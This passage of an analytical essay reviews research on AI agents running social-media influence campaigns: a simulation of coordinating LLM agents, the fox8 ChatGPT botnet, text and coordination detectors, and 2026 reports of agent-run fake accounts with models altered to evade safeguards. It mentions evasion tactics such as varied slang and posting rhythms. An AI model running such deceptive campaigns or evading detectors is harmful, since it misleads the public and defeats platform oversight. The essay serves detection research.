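Ten of the agents ran an influence campaign to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they had at the start. The other 40 simulated ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 were sympathetic to the campaign and half were opposed. A run lasted 50 steps. In each step the agents received recommended posts and could post, comment, re-share or follow.

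The researchers ran the simulation three times under each of three conditions:

- **Goal only:** the influence agents had the goal but did not know which other agents shared it.
- **Teammates known:** the prompt also named the other influence agents.
- **Joint planning:** every five steps, the influence agents also reviewed how their posts had done and proposed strategies. A separate agent ranked the proposals and sent back the top five.

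Orlando and colleagues conclude that naming the teammates produced nearly as much coordination as joint planning. Their averages allow a check on "nearly". The last column below, which is not in their paper, gives the share of the total gain that came from naming the teammates:

share = (teammates known − goal only) / (joint planning − goal only)

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Share of gain |
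|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of ties among influence agents | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 100% |
| Clustering of those ties | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 91% |
| Positive tone of their comments to each other | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 73% |
| Re-shares per post by ordinary agents | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | 61% |
| Similarity of their posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 50% |
| Overlap in what they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 43% |

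Density is the share of possible ties that exist. Ten agents can have 90 ties, counting each direction separately, so the number rose from about 67 to 80. The conclusion holds well for the network, but naming the teammates accounted for less than half of the gain in overlapping re-shares. The network result may also depend partly on the size of the group. Once 80 of 90 ties exist, joint planning can add few more, a problem the researchers acknowledge. The university's article *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that a later run with 500 agents gave consistent results, but includes no figures.

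It is also somewhat unclear what the second condition tested. The main text says that no agent received explicit coordination guidelines, but according to the appendix, the prompt that named the teammates also added "explicit instructions for coordination". If so, those instructions may partly explain why the agents coordinated more.

The simulation contained no detector. No agent could lose its account or learn that another had lost one, so the agents had nothing to adapt to. The results therefore cannot show evasion, only the traces such a group leaves when it pursues reach alone. To study adaptation, the researchers could add a detector that removes agents, tell the remaining agents about the removals, and compare them with agents in runs where the same number are removed at random. The remaining agents would be adapting if they changed their behaviour only when the removals followed a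 pattern, and if the changes made them harder to detect.

### Can text still identify a bot?

An early test came from a botnet, a group of bots under common control, that was active on Twitter in 2023. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT used when it refused a request, and found it in tweets by 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 accounts, about three quarters were probably people sharing ChatGPT's answers. But some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious news sites, and Yang and Menczer found 1,140 accounts that did so. They named the botnet "fox8" after one of the sites.

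The fox8 bots mostly promoted cryptocurrency. On average, 36% of their tweets were replies, compared with 3% for election bots in 2018. The two groups had different purposes, so the comparison does not show a trend, but the higher share of replies fits Ferrara's expectation that language models would let bots converse.

Botometer recognised almost none of the fox8 bots. Its makers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, and nothing suggests that the operator designed the bots to get past it. Yang and Menczer then tried OpenAI's own detector of AI-written text, averaging its scores over each account's tweets. This worked fairly well on a set made up half of fox8 bots and half of people, but the same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts. Yang and Menczer inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. The detector had particular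 trouble with short texts, scoring both "thank you" and "amen" as more likely to be AI-written than the average fox8 tweet. OpenAI later withdrew it.

Newer detectors do much better on the same bots. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues collected 73,521 messages in 17 languages that people had written on Reddit and Telegram. They had two language models imitate what each person would have written in the same discussion, then trained classifiers to tell the real messages from the imitations.

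On their own test data, their best classifier scored a random AI-written message above a random human one 97% of the time, an AUC of 0.97. On single fox8 tweets, the new classifiers scored only about 0.72, compared with 0.54 to 0.62 for older detectors. When the researchers averaged the scores of all an account's tweets, the best result rose to 0.99.

Averaging helps because chance errors cancel out while a consistent difference remains. If human and AI-written messages have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, and each message is independent, then the AUC for an average of n messages is

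AUC(n) = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(AUC(1)))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. Starting from 0.72 for one message, the formula gives 0.995 for 20. Trokhymovych and colleagues measured about 0.97 with 20 messages. One would expect a somewhat lower figure in practice, since messages from the same account resemble each other and so add less new information.

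The fox8 test still favoured the detector. The bots' tweets date from 2023 and are largely about cryptocurrency, while the human tweets are years older, so differences in date and subject may have helped. Yang and Menczer also found the bots only because the bots had posted ChatGPT's refusals by mistake. A more careful operator would have filtered those out, and Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their classifiers may struggle with more advanced bots. In their own data, text from the larger of the two language models was slightly harder to detect (the best classifier's AUC was 0.96 instead of 0.98).

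Even a good text detector could not establish that an account is a bot, because people also post AI-written text. Most of the accounts in Yang and Menczer's first sample were probably human. The new classifiers' developers advise against using them for automatic bans and did not test them on a random sample of accounts, the test that OpenAI's detector failed.

Ferrara was therefore right that a single post would become a poor clue to AI writing. A longer record of posts can still reveal it, at least when the bots are run as carelessly as those of 2023.

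### Can coordination still identify a group?

The fox8 bots also showed signs of coordination. They followed one another in a dense network, and a reply between two of them was about twelve times as likely as a reply between two accounts in a comparison group. But Yang and Menczer measured this after finding the bots through the three websites, so they did not test whether coordination detection would have found them. They also caution that the same signals may not work on other botnets.

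The simulated campaign left even stronger traces. The influence agents' posts had an average similarity of 0.89 to 0.91, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary agents. Their re-shares overlapped about three times as much. Both differences were already large when the agents had only a common goal. Luceri told Ballon that automated campaigns could be "much harder to detect", but according to the same article, the researchers think platforms can still find them from how accounts behave together.

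That is plausible, but the comparison makes the task look easier than it is. The influence agents shared a goal and most of a prompt, while the ordinary agents had varied profiles and belonged to two opposing camps. On a real platform, a detector also has to distinguish a fake campaign from activists or fans who share a cause and post about it at the same time. A harder test would include ordinary agents who all support one candidate without working together.

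Other researchers expect coordination to become a weaker signal. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe swarms of AI agents that keep stable identities, pursue a common aim and vary what they post. Such agents could use local slang and post at different rhythms to evade detectors that look for synchrony. The researchers call defence "a persistent arms race between detection and evasion" and predict that attackers will adapt to each new detector.

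Schroeder and colleagues nevertheless recommend that platforms monitor constantly for unusual coordination. They want to make manipulation harder, since they do not expect to prevent it entirely. "The Rise of Social Bots" had made a similar point about deception. Filippo Menczer is an author of both papers and also worked on the fox8 study and the new text classifiers, so the agreement among these papers is not independent confirmation.

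The article offers no measurements to support its forecast that coordination will become harder to detect. The simulation does not contradict that forecast, because its agents had no reason to look independent, whereas real operators would. Looking independent might somewhat reduce their reach. In the simulation, ordinary agents re-shared the campaign's posts most under joint planning, when the influence agents' own re-shares also overlapped most. This is only a hint, because joint planning changed several things at once.

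### Agent-run campaigns in 2026

In September 2026 *The New York Times* reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts. According to a summary of the investigation in *The Jerusalem Post* that month, US officials said this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese open models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. The officials also said developers had altered the models so the agents could evade safeguards against fake users.

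If the officials are right, the developers were deliberately trying to avoid detection, which the two-election study could not establish. But the summary does not describe operators changing their bots after a platform improved its defences, which an arms race requires. It does not explain how investigators traced the accounts either, so readers cannot tell whether text or coordination exposed them. It also leaves out any campaign that went undetected.

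The most detailed example is IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv that reportedly ran about 1,000 AI-driven accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ahead of the Israeli elections. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns and describes the work as defensive research. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 were operational, and that the agents had not been very successful at boosting engagement. He had an interest in playing down the effect, but if he is right, agents that can run a campaign by themselves may still not run it effectively.

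The purchase also matters for Ferrara's turn to provenance, because checking people's identity when they open an account does not stop them from selling it later. Schroeder and colleagues, who also favour stronger provenance, point out that criminals can hijack verified accounts and that millions of people have no identity documents. They suggest rechecking accounts periodically while still letting people post anonymously.

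Even a campaign that avoids detection may not change anyone's mind. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) writes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains an open question whether they influence public opinion. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the best-known campaign before generative AI, Russia's Twitter operation in 2016. That research found that 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, and it detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They also cite laboratory experiments in which language models did shift people's firmly held beliefs. But the participants had agreed to a conversation, so the results may not apply to people scrolling past a bot's post.

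The simulation does not help much here. More than 80% of the sympathetic agents used the campaign's hashtag after being shown only ten of its posts, while the opposed agents took longer. But the agents were language models simulating voters, and, as Orlando and colleagues note, using a hashtag does not mean agreeing with the campaign.
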